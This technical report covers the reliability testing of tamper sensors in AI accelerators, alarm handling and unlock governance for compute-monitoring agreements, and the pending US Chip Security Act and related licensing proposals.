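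**High-temperature operation** ages the transistors. JEDEC's *Temperature, Bias, and Operating Life* (2017) requires a chip temperature of at least 125 °C and normally the highest supply voltage the device allows. It also describes a low-temperature version, at −10 °C or colder, meant to find failures from hot carriers. Hot-carrier wear is worse in the cold in some manufacturing processes and worse in the heat in others, so a delay chain needs both tests. The current edition is JEDEC's *Temperature, Bias, and Operating Life* (2022), and the international counterpart, IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), is based on it.

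**Humidity and storage** tests check for damage from moisture and long exposure to heat. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* keeps the device under voltage in hot, damp air. In the storage test, the device is unpowered. An early version of that test, JEDEC's *Test Method A103-A*, set 150 °C for 1,000 hours. The method is now called *High Temperature Storage Life* (JEDEC, 2021).

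**Warpage measurement** began with JEDEC's *High Temperature Package Warpage Measurement Methodology* (2005), which describes how to measure how far a package deviates from flat across soldering temperatures. Testing a tamper sensor requires the same measurement from −40 °C to 95 °C, with the mesh reading logged alongside the package's shape.

The conditions in the next table come from two notices by the chipmaker onsemi. *Final Product/Process Change Notification* (2024) covers a small logic chip, and *Generic FPCN24896Z* covers a voltage regulator. Makers of large packages use milder temperature cycles, typically −40 °C to 125 °C.

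| Test | Edition | onsemi's conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature cycling | A104F.01, 2023 | −65 °C to 150 °C, 500 cycles | 0 of 231 |
| Power and temperature cycling | A105D, 2020 | −40 °C to 125 °C, 500 cycles | 0 of 135 |
| Power cycling | A122B, 2023 | not listed | – |
| High-temperature operation | A108G, 2022 | 125 °C, 1,008 hours | 0 of 231 |
| Humidity under voltage | A110E, 2021 | 130 °C, 85% humidity | not listed |
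| High-temperature storage | A103E.01, 2021 | 150 °C, 1,008 hours | 0 of 231 |
| Warpage | B112, 2023 | not listed | – |

### Keeping the sensor switched on

These tests check whether a chip still works. Under the 2017 operating-life method, the tester measures each device at the start, at chosen intervals and at the end, and may take a measurement up to 168 hours after removing the power. A chip whose sensor raised 50 false alarms in the chamber and recovered before it was measured would therefore pass.

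Delaying measurement after a stress test also hides drift, because some transistor wear reverses when the power is off. JEDEC allows for late measurements by requiring up to 24 more hours of stress for each week of delay. But nobody reads the sensor while it is hot and under load, when a delay chain is slowest.

The sensor should take readings throughout every powered test. The log should include the raw reading, the temperature beside the sensor, the supply voltage and the time. At one reading a second and four bytes a reading, 1,000 hours of readings take up about 14 megabytes per sensor.

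The tester should count every crossing of the alarm threshold, including single readings that a persistence check would ignore. Over 1,000 hours, 231 sensors take about 830 million readings. If none is corrupted, the true rate of corrupted readings is probably below 2.8 per billion. At that rate, the example fleet could still have about 44,000 corrupted readings among the 1.6 × 10¹³ it takes in five years, so a test with no corrupted readings can't justify locking an accelerator on a single reading.

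The tamper response has to be off during these tests, or the first alarm would end the measurement. Similarly, if a chip shuts itself down when it overheats, JEDEC doesn't let testers run it in a way that could trigger the shutdown. The response then needs a separate test, on a few parts the manufacturer is willing to lose.

A sensor reading that crosses the limit should count as a false alarm if the package is within its recorded normal range, or if the reading stays beyond the limit after the package has returned to that range. A crossing at 125 °C is not a failure, because that temperature is outside a healthy accelerator's range and a recoverable pause is the right response.

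A buyer can make a false alarm count as a failure without changing any JEDEC method. Under the 2017 operating-life method, a device fails if it doesn't meet the procurement document, so the buyer can write the requirement into that document.

A working accelerator's heat would dry it out during the humidity test, so the HAST method calls for switching the voltage on and off once the die is at least 10 °C hotter than the chamber. Continuous voltage is acceptable for a device that dissipates less than 200 milliwatts, so the tester can leave the compute dies off, power only the sensor and log its readings through the whole soak. The accelerator should then run at full load in a server, with logging still on, to record the sensor's drift as the package dries.

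Manufacturers usually use separate parts for each test. onsemi, for example, put 693 samples of the logic chip through simulated assembly, enough for three later tests of 231 each. With separate parts, no single part ends up with both aged transistors and a cracked underfill, as an accelerator might after four years. At least one group of sensors should therefore go through assembly, humidity, cycling and high-temperature operation in sequence.

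### Board assembly, new coolers and repair

Since JESD47 covers only loose devices, the sensor also needs testing on a real board under a clamped cooler. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of and Failure Mechanisms Associated with Assembled Solid State Surface-Mount* (2023) covers devices after assembly. The board and cooler resist bending, which may help a mesh in the substrate, but the cooler's pressure can load the mesh unevenly.

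Replacing a heat sink is easy to simulate. A technician removes and refits the heat sink ten times on each of 20 boards, with fresh thermal interface material each time, and the tester records the sensor reading after every refit at the same temperature. The spread of the 200 readings shows how much of the drift allowance an ordinary repair uses. If the spread is large, the accelerator needs a new baseline, approved by an authorised person, after each repair.

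Some repairs heat the board to replace a neighbouring part, so the tester should put some finished boards through another reflow pass, unpowered, and check the first start afterwards. If the enclosure derives a key from its mesh, the check should include a first start with the board cold, at 15 °C.

The sensor also needs a test that simulates shipping. onsemi stored 75 of its voltage regulators at −40 °C for 168 hours without a failure. For a tamper sensor, the important measurement is how its reading compares with the factory baseline after the package has warmed up. Vibration during the cold stage would make the test more realistic, particularly for a battery-backed sensor that stays on in transit.

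### How many years of heating and cooling a test represents

Engineers convert chamber cycles into cycles in service with a formula named after Coffin and Manson, who studied metal fatigue in the 1950s. The acceleration factor is

AF = (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)ⁿ

where ΔT is the temperature swing and n depends on the material. Going from −40 °C to 125 °C is a swing of 165 K. If the package swings by 60 K in service and n is 2, then AF = (165/60)² ≈ 7.6. A test of 1,000 cycles then represents about 7,600 cycles in service, or four a day for five years.

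Solder deforms permanently even in small cycles and has an exponent of roughly 1 to 3. Harder metals are around 3 to 5. Brittle materials such as silicon and its insulating layers are often between 6 and 9, because a crack hardly grows unless the stress is high. With an exponent of 6, the same 1,000 chamber cycles would represent 430,000 cycles in service. Copper traces are somewhere in between, and the fatigue figures given earlier imply an exponent above 3.

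The choice of exponent matters much more for the temperature swings an accelerator goes through in use. The next table gives the number of 165 K chamber cycles needed to represent five years of each of three kinds of swing. The 5 K size of the short power swings is an assumption.

| Five years in service | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,300 full cycles of 60 K, four a day | 970 | 350 | 130 |
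| 146,000 training pauses of 40 K | 8,600 | 2,100 | 500 |
| 16 million short power swings of 5 K | 14,700 | 450 | 13 |

If the damage adds up from cycle to cycle, reproducing the accelerator's life takes about 24,000 chamber cycles with an exponent of 2 and about 640 with an exponent of 4. The ordinary 1,000-cycle test would therefore cover 4% of that life if the exponent is 2 and more than all of it if the exponent is 4. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic at n = 2, because a 5 K swing may do no permanent damage.

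The safe approach is to use the lowest plausible exponent for each material, since too high an exponent makes the test seem to represent more field use than it does. A better option is for the manufacturer to measure the exponent by cycling two groups of sensors over different temperature ranges, both below the underfill's glass transition. For instance, if the typical sensor raised its first false alarm after 3,000 cycles in the group cycled over 165 K and after 5,200 cycles in the group cycled over 125 K, the exponent would be about 2.

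Power cycling on a test bench avoids much of this extrapolation, because the swings can be the same size as in service. An accelerator cycled between idle and full load once every two minutes goes through 146,000 pauses in about 200 days.

### How many years of ageing a test represents

Steady heat speeds up transistor wear, chemical changes in resin and the drying of grease. The usual formula is that of the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

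AF = exp[ (E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test) ]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up the process. JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016) collects activation energies and other acceleration factors for different failure mechanisms. When the mechanism is unknown, engineers commonly assume an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts.

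For 1,000 hours at 125 °C, the formula gives:

| Activation energy | Equivalent time at 60 °C | Equivalent time at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 7.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.7 eV | 6.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.0 eV | 34 years | 3 years |

An air-cooled accelerator that runs near 85 °C would need over 4,000 hours in the chamber to simulate five years of use, even at an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts.

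For delay chains, a mistake in the activation energy matters less than the table suggests, because drift from bias temperature instability grows with roughly the sixth root of time. Suppose the designer assumes 0.7 eV but the true value is 0.3 eV. The test then represents 7.5 months at 60 °C instead of six years, but drift after five years would be only about 40% greater than in the test. Adding 40% to the drift allowance would cover the mistake. A larger allowance would not help with cracks, because a mesh trace either conducts or doesn't.

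The sixth-root rule also gives an estimate of how much early drift the hot run suggested above would remove. onsemi runs 2,400 parts at 125 °C for 48 hours to look for early failures. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, that run would age a delay chain as much as about three and a half months at 60 °C, enough to cause roughly 60% of the drift expected in five years. Some of that drift will reverse while the accelerator waits to be sold.

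Moisture swelling needs no acceleration formula because it stops once the resin is saturated, and the tester can weigh the package to see when it stops absorbing water.

### How many parts to test

If n parts go through a test without a false alarm, the true proportion that would raise one is, at 90% confidence, below about

p = 2.3 / n

Seeing no false alarms in 231 parts shows only, with 90% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of parts would raise one. That limit is 2.3 divided by 231, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If the true proportion were higher, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be under 10%. If the test represents five years of use, the limit is equivalent to about 230 FIT, slightly above the most lenient permitted rate calculated earlier.

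| Rate to show | Chance per accelerator in five years | Parts needed, no false alarms | Parts needed, one allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 FIT | 0.92% | 250 | 420 |
| 100 FIT | 0.44% | 530 | 890 |
| 15 FIT | 0.066% | 3,500 | 5,900 |
| 1 FIT | 0.0044% | 53,000 | 89,000 |

Each of these parts would have to run for five years if the test were given no credit for acceleration. With that credit, the result depends on the activation energy. A test of 231 parts for 1,008 hours at 125 °C supports a claim of about 180 FIT at 60 °C if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but only about 1,800 FIT if it is 0.3.

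Running this test on 530 real accelerators at $55,000 each would cost $29 million, nearly three times what the example fleet can afford to lose to false lockouts over five years. JEDEC's power cycling method permits engineering samples with built-in heaters, so a mesh or coating can be tested in packages without working processors. Delay chains must be tested on silicon from the accelerator's own manufacturing process, but a small test chip is enough.

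A rule that allows no false alarms also rejects good sensors. Suppose a design's true false-alarm rate is 50 FIT, half the 100 FIT allowed. A test of 530 parts would produce 1.2 false alarms on average, so the design would pass only about a third of the time. The manufacturer might then widen the alarm limits to pass, which makes missed detections more likely. It would be better to agree in advance on a larger sample and allow one or two false alarms.

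The parts must also come from several production lots. The usual sample is 231 parts, 77 from each of three lots. If one lot in ten had badly cured underfill, all three sampled lots would still be good 73% of the time. Showing that fewer than 10% of lots are bad takes 22 good lots in a row, so the manufacturer has to keep testing samples after production begins.

### Learning more from fewer parts

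A pass or fail result gives little information about how close a sensor came to its limit. Suppose 50 aged delay sensors have lost an average of 3.5 steps of a five-step allowance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 steps between parts. The average remaining margin is 1.5 steps, or five standard deviations. If the loss is normally distributed, a measured margin of 3.1 standard deviations on 50 parts is enough to show 100 FIT at 90% confidence, and 4.5 is enough to show 1 FIT. Showing a failure rate 100 times lower therefore takes about 45% more margin, rather than 100 times as many parts.

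This works for gradual drift, where every part changes a little and the measurements follow a smooth curve, but not for cracks, because a trace about to break has nearly the same resistance as a new one. It also doesn't reveal a rare manufacturing defect that none of the 50 parts has.

For cracks, the tester can continue past the required number of cycles until most of the sensors fail. A Weibull distribution usually describes the result:

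F(N) = 1 − exp[ −(N/η)^β ]

F is the share of sensors that have failed after N cycles, η is the number of cycles by which 63% have failed, and β describes how close together the failures are. If the required life is 970 cycles, η is 3,000 and β is 4, the formula predicts that about 1.1% of sensors would fail within their required life, more than twice the 0.44% that 100 FIT allows. Meeting that limit would require an η of about 3,800 cycles, which takes about 11 weeks to reach at two cycles an hour. An IEC qualification guideline (2021) includes a Weibull method for choosing sample sizes and test conditions.

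The prediction is sensitive to β, which 20 failures can't determine precisely. Raising β from 4 to 6 lowers the predicted share from 1.1% to 0.11%. Cutting open the failed parts to find the cause matters as much as the statistics. If half the sensors failed from a cracked trace and half from a corroded connection, a single curve fitted to all the failures would predict neither kind.

Between tests, simulating strain in the substrate can fill some gaps by showing whether a new cooler design would move the weak point and which corner of a mesh will crack first, so the tester can put extra sensors there. The simulation can't produce a false-alarm rate by itself. Physics models need to be checked against measured warpage before anyone uses them to justify a smaller test, because the simple two-layer estimate overstated one package's movement fourfold.

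### A trial with the response disabled

Laboratory tests don't reproduce a whole data centre, so the last step before enabling lockouts is to install accelerators there with their sensors working normally and logging alarms, but with the tamper response turned off.

If 10,000 accelerators ran for six months without a false alarm, the false alarm rate would probably be below 53 FIT. Running the whole example fleet without a false alarm would lower that limit to 32 FIT after one month, but lowering it to 1 FIT would take about two years and eight months, most of the fleet's useful life.

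These rates apply only to accelerators as old as those in the trial. Running a fleet for six months provides no data on fatigue in the fourth year. The operator can install a small group of accelerators early and give them the hottest positions and the most variable workloads, so that they wear ahead of the rest. If their sensors begin to drift past the predicted range, the operator has some months to correct the others.

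The trial should include events that affect many accelerators at once, which laboratories rarely test. The operator can raise the coolant temperature, cut power to a row of racks and install a firmware update while the sensors log throughout. If each of 10,000 accelerators restarts 17 times, the sensors have 170,000 chances to derive a wrong key. A failure rate of one in 10,000 restarts would produce about 17 wrong keys.

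Disabling the tamper response during a trial leaves the accelerators less protected, and an attacker might open one then. The trial therefore suits owners who don't yet rely on the sensor to enforce an agreement, and each enclosure should preferably have tamper-evident seals. Enabling the response should permanently end trial mode, for example by blowing a fuse. If an alarm goes off during the trial, testers should physically inspect the accelerator before counting the alarm as false.

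### Attacking the aged parts

A sensor that no longer detects tampering can still pass all these tests. If the amplifier behind a mesh fails and its output stays at a normal value, the log will show no false alarms. Partial failures have the same effect, such as a delay chain that has slowed so much that it no longer detects a voltage above its upper limit.

The parts that have finished the stress tests should therefore face real attacks. JEDEC treats power cycling as destructive, so the manufacturer can't sell them anyway. The attacks need to be the same ones the design claimed to detect when new:

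- a 0.3 mm drill hole through the mesh, including at a die corner
- a bypass of 1% of a trace
- a voltage or clock glitch
- a cover opened while the package is very cold
- a slow change in the reading, to test whether the baseline follows it

The manufacturer should test each attack at the coldest and hottest normal temperatures and just after a change in load. Some of the parts tested should have a baseline that has already moved to the end of its allowance, in the direction that makes the attack hardest to detect. The manufacturer should also attack the same number of new parts, to separate the effect of ageing from a weakness in the design.

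Detection tests need fewer parts than false-alarm tests because the requirement is looser. If the sensor detects all 22 attacks in a test, the miss rate is below 10% at 90% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 45 attacks, and below 1% takes 230, again with every attack detected. Each type of attack needs its own test, because detecting 200 drill holes is not evidence that the sensor detects voltage glitches. These limits apply in the field only if attackers there are no better than the ones in the laboratory.

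FIPS 140-3, the current American standard for cryptographic modules, treats abnormal temperatures as a security risk. At its third security level, a module must either detect temperatures and voltages outside its normal range and shut down or erase its secrets, or pass tests showing that such conditions don't compromise its security. At the fourth and highest level, it must detect and respond to them. The laboratory heats and cools the module and changes its supply voltage until it reacts, which counts as success.

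The standard sets no maximum false-alarm rate, so a module that erased its keys in ordinary warm weather could still meet the tamper requirement. JEDEC's tests include no attacks, so they don't show whether the sensor detects tampering. A buyer needs results from both sets of tests on the same parts.

### Acceptance checklist

A buyer could use the following list before enabling lockouts. The numbers are for a sensor with a 100 FIT requirement and five years in service.

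| Check | Accept the sensor if |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | the purchase contract counts any false alarm in the normal range as a failure |
| Logging | the tester recorded raw readings, temperature and supply voltage throughout every powered test |
| Assembly | the parts went through three reflow passes before stress, and the manufacturer recorded the baseline afterwards |
| Temperature cycling | the cycles cover five years of full cycles and training pauses at the lowest plausible exponent |
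| Power cycling | real accelerators, under their own coolers, went through the expected number of pauses |
| Ageing | the chamber time covers five years at the hottest normal temperature, with a measured activation energy |
| Humidity, storage and shipping | the first start afterwards raised no alarm, and neither did the drying period |
| Cooler changes and repair | ten refits and one extra reflow stayed within the drift allowance, or the design includes an authorised new baseline |
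| Sample size | 530 parts raised no false alarm or 890 raised at most one, from at least three lots |
| Margin | the average aged part is at least 3.1 standard deviations inside its limit, measured on 50 parts |
| Detection after ageing | aged parts detected all of at least 45 attacks of each type |
| Extreme conditions | overheating or loss of power caused at most a recoverable lock |
| Trial | 10,000 accelerators ran for six months with the response off, through deliberate coolant, power and firmware events, without a false alarm |
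| After release | the manufacturer tests every new lot, and one group of accelerators stays ahead of the fleet in age |

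## Handling an alarm in the field and keeping governance credible

Sensors that pass every acceptance check will still raise false alarms. At 100 FIT, the example fleet has about 88 a year, so the operator needs a routine for handling them. If a regulator or treaty partner also relies on the sensors, the routine has to convince that party as well.

### From alarm to decision

The cheap checks come first. The times below are suggestions that would return most healthy accelerators to work within three days.

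| Time after the alarm | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | save the sensor's history and count the accelerators in alarm | the operator's software |
| One hour | compare the history with the building's temperature and power logs, then repeat the reading at a known temperature | operator |
| One day | compare readings from neighbouring accelerators and from the same production lot | operator and manufacturer |
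| Two days | examine the enclosure | an inspector who doesn't work for the operator |
| Three days | restore, replace or escalate | whoever holds the right to unlock |

A technician's first instinct is to restart a stopped machine, but restarting can overwrite the readings that led up to the alarm. Before a restart, the software should copy the raw readings, the temperature and supply voltage, the stored baseline and the firmware version. Thirty days of readings take up only about 10 megabytes per sensor.

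Both sides have to trust the copy of the log in the chip's permanent memory. If the tamper response erases the chip's signing key, the chip can't sign its log afterwards. It could instead sign a short digest of the log every minute while it is healthy and send it to a verifier. Nobody could then change the log unnoticed, except for entries from the last minute. Those entries include the alarm, so the inspector also needs the copy in permanent memory.

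Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that each device log when it powers on and off, and that its owner explain the gaps at inspection. They want to expose chips that someone switched off to tamper with them. The log would also help an innocent operator, who could show that a gap matches a power cut across the whole row.

An alarm is less likely to mean tampering if the building's logs show a heat or power event at the same time. Suppose seven in ten false alarms coincide with such an event, but only one in ten real attacks does. A matching event then cuts the odds of tampering to a seventh of what they were, and the absence of one triples them. Those shares are guesses, and an attacker who can overheat a cooling loop can make an attack coincide with a heat event. The operator also keeps the logs and could edit them. Aarne and Petrie propose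 tamper-resistant cameras, installed by a trusted party, that watch the cluster without revealing what it computes. Their footage would be better evidence than the operator's logs.

Readings from nearby accelerators can help explain an alarm even if none of those accelerators has alarmed. If every sensor on a cooling loop moved in the same direction and one crossed its limit, the loop is the likely cause.

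Faults in a production lot show up more slowly. A lot of 1,000 accelerators at 100 FIT should average 0.9 false alarms a year. Three in a year would be unremarkable, since about six of the fleet's 100 lots would have at least three by chance. Only about one lot in 480 would have five or more by chance, so five is a sensible threshold for asking the manufacturer to investigate. The manufacturer should also check accelerators from the same lot in other buildings, to tell a bad lot from a bad location.

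When a coolant failure locks all 576 accelerators on one loop, inspecting every enclosure would take too long, but releasing them all at once could help an attacker who caused the failure as cover. If ten enclosures had been tampered with, inspecting a random 150 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one had been, the inspector would need to check about 550 for the same chance. The inspector should therefore start with any accelerator whose reading stayed abnormal after the loop cooled.

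The inspection should begin with methods that leave the enclosure intact, such as photographs, seal checks and X-rays, because cutting it open destroys evidence and usually the accelerator. An inspector who knows which unit raised the alarm may see damage because they expect it. Mixing in healthy units without saying which is which avoids this, and also measures how often inspectors report tampering in a healthy unit. Showing at 90% confidence that this rate is under 1% takes about 230 such inspections without a mistake.

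The decision needs three results: a harmless cause, confirmed tampering, or no explanation. If the cause is harmless, the accelerator gets new keys, along with a new baseline if its package has changed permanently. The old baseline should stay on file so that a series of small approved changes remains visible. If the alarm has no explanation, the accelerator could return to service on less sensitive work, and a second unexplained alarm would mean replacing it.

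Replacing an accelerator that has a faulty sensor creates a security problem, because the old one may still compute perfectly well. Aarne and Petrie want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Without that rule, owners could easily use false alarms to move working accelerators out of the monitored fleet.

### Who may unlock an accelerator

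The operator could unlock fastest, within minutes, which is reasonable if the sensor protects only the operator's own data. But under a regulation or treaty, the sensor is meant to monitor the operator.

The manufacturer has the factory baseline and knows the design, but it also has reasons to be partial. It may prefer to blame an operator rather than admit that a production lot is defective, or to sell a new accelerator rather than release an old one. Its government could order it to refuse foreign customers, and a thief who stole its unlocking key could release every tampered accelerator of that model. A regulator has less commercial interest but will probably be slower, and foreign owners may fear that it will withhold releases during a trade dispute.

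Several holders can share the right to issue a release by splitting the key so that, for example, any three of five can use it together. Suppose each holder answers a valid request within a day 95% of the time and wrongly approves 1% of requests for tampered accelerators.

| Rule | Healthy accelerator released within a day | Tampered accelerator released by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 95% | 1% |
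| Any one of five | over 99.99% | 4.9% |
| Any three of five | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| All five | 77% | almost never |

The figures assume that the holders decide independently. If three of the five belong to one alliance, that alliance decides alone.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar choice for operating licences, which a chip would have to renew regularly to keep working. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that disabling someone's chips would require all of those states to agree. That protects owners well against abuse, but it would be a poor rule for tamper alarms because a state that had opened its own accelerators could release them itself. The accused state's holder should abstain, and at least three of the other four would still answer within a day 98.6% of the time.

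Each release should name one accelerator and include a fresh random number from it, so that nobody can reuse the release. The holders should not be able to lock an accelerator. Even so, someone could trigger an alarm with heat, and a hostile majority of holders could then refuse to release the accelerator. A lock caused only by temperature or supply voltage should therefore end automatically once conditions return to normal, while a lock caused by a broken mesh should wait for a decision.

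Aarne and Petrie also describe a baseline ruleset, a fallback that would always allow computations in small clusters with little network bandwidth. This would let an operator keep some work going during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie expect the ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions. It would also be unsafe after a mesh breach, because the attacker may already control the processor that enforces the limit.

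A fast response hardly matters for a single lockout, because leaving a tray of four accelerators idle for three days costs about $1,700. When hundreds lock at once, a large job may have to wait, so the holders need an emergency procedure and someone on call.

### Two false lockouts in consumer products

Apple's Error 53 shows what happens when a security check treats a repair as an attack. The home button on an iPhone 6 contains a fingerprint reader that Apple pairs with the phone's processor. Some owners had independent shops replace the button, and their phones worked until they updated or restored the software. The phones then displayed "error 53" and stopped working altogether.

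After press reports in February 2016, Apple first defended the check as a security measure. About two weeks later it apologised, said it had intended the check only as a factory test, and released software that revived the phones but left the fingerprint reader off unless Apple had paired it. This was a better response than disabling the whole phone, because it disabled only the part in doubt. Apple also reimbursed customers who had paid for a replacement phone.

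Australia's consumer regulator sued Apple for telling at least 275 customers that they had no right to a remedy because someone other than Apple had repaired their device. In June 2018 the Federal Court ordered Apple to pay A$9 million, and Apple ran a compensation programme that covered about 5,000 people. The penalty was for misleading customers about their rights, so it doesn't establish that the lockout itself was unlawful.

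For about 19 hours on 24 and 25 August 2007, Microsoft's Windows Genuine Advantage service, which checked whether copies of Windows were legitimate, wrongly told some customers that theirs were pirated. Affected computers running Windows Vista lost some features. Microsoft put the number of affected systems at under 12,000. Staff had accidentally put unfinished software on the live servers. They reversed the change quickly, but the validation servers kept giving wrong answers until the next day. Customers recovered by running the check again. Microsoft seems not to have been fined.

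Microsoft had planned for Windows to treat a copy as genuine if the server didn't respond, but it hadn't planned for the server to return a wrong answer. A wrong answer can also stop an accelerator that needs a server's permission to run, so a second server under separate control should confirm any refusal before the accelerator acts on it.

Four months later, Microsoft announced that the next Vista update would replace the mode that severely restricted unlicensed copies with repeated warnings. It cited customer feedback, but there is no evidence that the August failure was the deciding reason.

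### When an alarm becomes an accusation

Besides causing downtime, a false alarm can lead customers to leave or a government to suspend export licences before anyone has examined the enclosure. With one real attack in the example fleet, more than 99% of alarms are false, so penalties based on alarms alone would almost always fall on operators who had done nothing wrong.

Operators who deal with false alarms will press for wider alarm limits, and so will the manufacturer if it pays for replacements. The regulator hears complaints about false alarms but doesn't learn of attacks that wider limits miss. It should therefore ask for new attack tests on aged parts before approving a change of limits.

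Frequent false alarms also make real violators harder to detect. Suppose inspectors find a cause for 90% of the fleet's 88 false alarms a year, leaving about nine unexplained. Seventeen or more unexplained alarms would occur by chance in under 1% of years, so an inspector could reasonably treat that many as grounds for a wider investigation. A violator who tampers with eight accelerators a year, skillfully enough that inspections are inconclusive, would stay below that limit about half the time. At 15 FIT, unexplained false alarms average 1.3 a year and the same reasoning sets the limit at six, which this violator would exceed every year.

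Aarne and Petrie describe the same problem with missing chips. A state could divert some accelerators to a secret data centre and claim to have lost them, and the claim is believable only if chips do go missing at some background rate. They suggest rebuilding confidence by denying operating licences to the missing chips. If an alarm is disputed, the accused state could offer to destroy the accelerators involved, which at $55,000 each is a cheap way to settle a disagreement between governments.

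Random inspections help detect large violations. If inspectors examine one accelerator in a thousand and a state has tampered with 1,000, they have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. For a single tampered accelerator, the chance is 0.1%, so inspectors still have to rely mainly on the alarm to find it.

**A mistaken alarm could also end an agreement.** Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that can keep an agreement on AI or break it secretly. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth W, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that the first side to defect wins an otherwise survivable race, the agreement is stable when

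W(1 − c)p < 1

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, p has to be below 0.74. The model assumes that the agreement collapses when one side detects any violation, and it leaves out mistaken detections. Suppose there is a chance q that a false alarm eventually destroys the agreement, after which each side has an even chance of winning the race. Keeping the agreement is then worth only

1 − q + qW(1 − c)/2

If q is 50%, this comes to 0.84, and p must be below 0.62. The numbers are illustrative, but false alarms make cheating more attractive even to a state that would otherwise comply. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real behaviour ranges from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre, and that how states handle the ambiguous cases may matter a great deal for stability.

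The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with ambiguous findings for decades. Its inspectors seal containers and put cameras in storage halls. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they have lost track of the material for a time, and they usually measure it again. In statistical checks on a state's accounts, the IAEA normally sets the false-alarm probability at 5% or less, to limit how many apparent losses it has to investigate.

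Where measuring again would be difficult, the IAEA can use two devices that fail in different ways, such as a seal and a camera. A state must file a special report if containment changes unexpectedly and someone could have removed material, which gives an honest operator the chance to come forward first. If doubt remains, the case can reach the agency's Board of Governors, which must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

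These steps don't always settle the matter. In June 2021 an attack, which Iran called sabotage, damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there. When Iran presented the remains, the camera's data storage was missing. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras, and the IAEA rejected that claim. Iran agreed to replacement cameras only in December, after months without monitoring.

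After a tamper alarm, an accelerator is harder to check than a container of plutonium. Inspectors can reweigh plutonium to see whether any is missing. They can confirm that an accelerator is present and intact, but that doesn't show whether someone copied its signing key. After an unexplained alarm, the verifier should therefore cancel the old key and stop accepting reports signed with it, even if the enclosure looks undamaged.

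### What Congress is about to require

American legislation deals mainly with where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, responds to the smuggling of AI chips to China. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department a year to require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. Site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and signals to a trusted server would all qualify.

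The draft bill would require exporters to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to, but it doesn't say whether a sensor alarm counts. If every alarm did, exporters would send about 88 reports a year for the example fleet, nearly all of them wrong. Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms, including their reliability, their cost and how easily someone could defeat them, but the draft doesn't ask for a false-alarm rate. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that opposes the bill, the Senate version would have Commerce and the Defense Department also examine ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function.

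The Act is now close to passing. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported on 11 November 2026 that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, but that the administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* then reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put it in the final package. The Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

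On 30 November, Nvidia said that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for reporting which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery and that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

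Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the Act, plans a stricter bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, according to Infobae. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. In an earlier version that Reuters reported, unlicensed chips would not boot.

### Location checks, licences and tamper lockouts

A location check times a signal between the chip and a server at a known place. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after t milliseconds means the chip is within about 100t kilometres of the server. Network congestion makes the chip look farther away, by up to 100 kilometres for each extra millisecond. Repeating the test and keeping the shortest time removes most of that error. However, someone who has extracted the chip's signing key could answer from a computer near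 the server, so the check depends on tamper protection.

| | Location check | Operating licence | Tamper lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | a late or missing reply | a missing or expired licence | a sensor reading past its limit |
| Harmless cause | network delay, or a chip in storage | a server fault or a late renewal | heat, bending, ageing or repair |
| Immediate effect | an investigation | the chip stops or won't start | the chip stops and may lose its keys |
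| Scale of one error | a region's network | every chip that uses the licence server | usually one chip, or one cooling loop |

Unlike the Chip Security Act, Foster's plan would disable diverted chips, and it would do so without a tamper sensor. A server fault like Microsoft's would then matter much more. If a 100,000-accelerator job had to check licences at every restart, and the licence server was down, the job would stop at its first hardware failure, within about 18 minutes at the rate Meta reported. Nineteen idle hours would cost $11.4 million, more than the fleet's five-year allowance for false lockouts.

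Industry groups object even to location checks. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer called the required on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing them could undermine trust in American chips. Trade groups also argued that the technology needed testing at global scale and that many data centres have no outside connection. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal doesn't prove diversion or tampering. It recommends that the standards institute NIST review the technology first.

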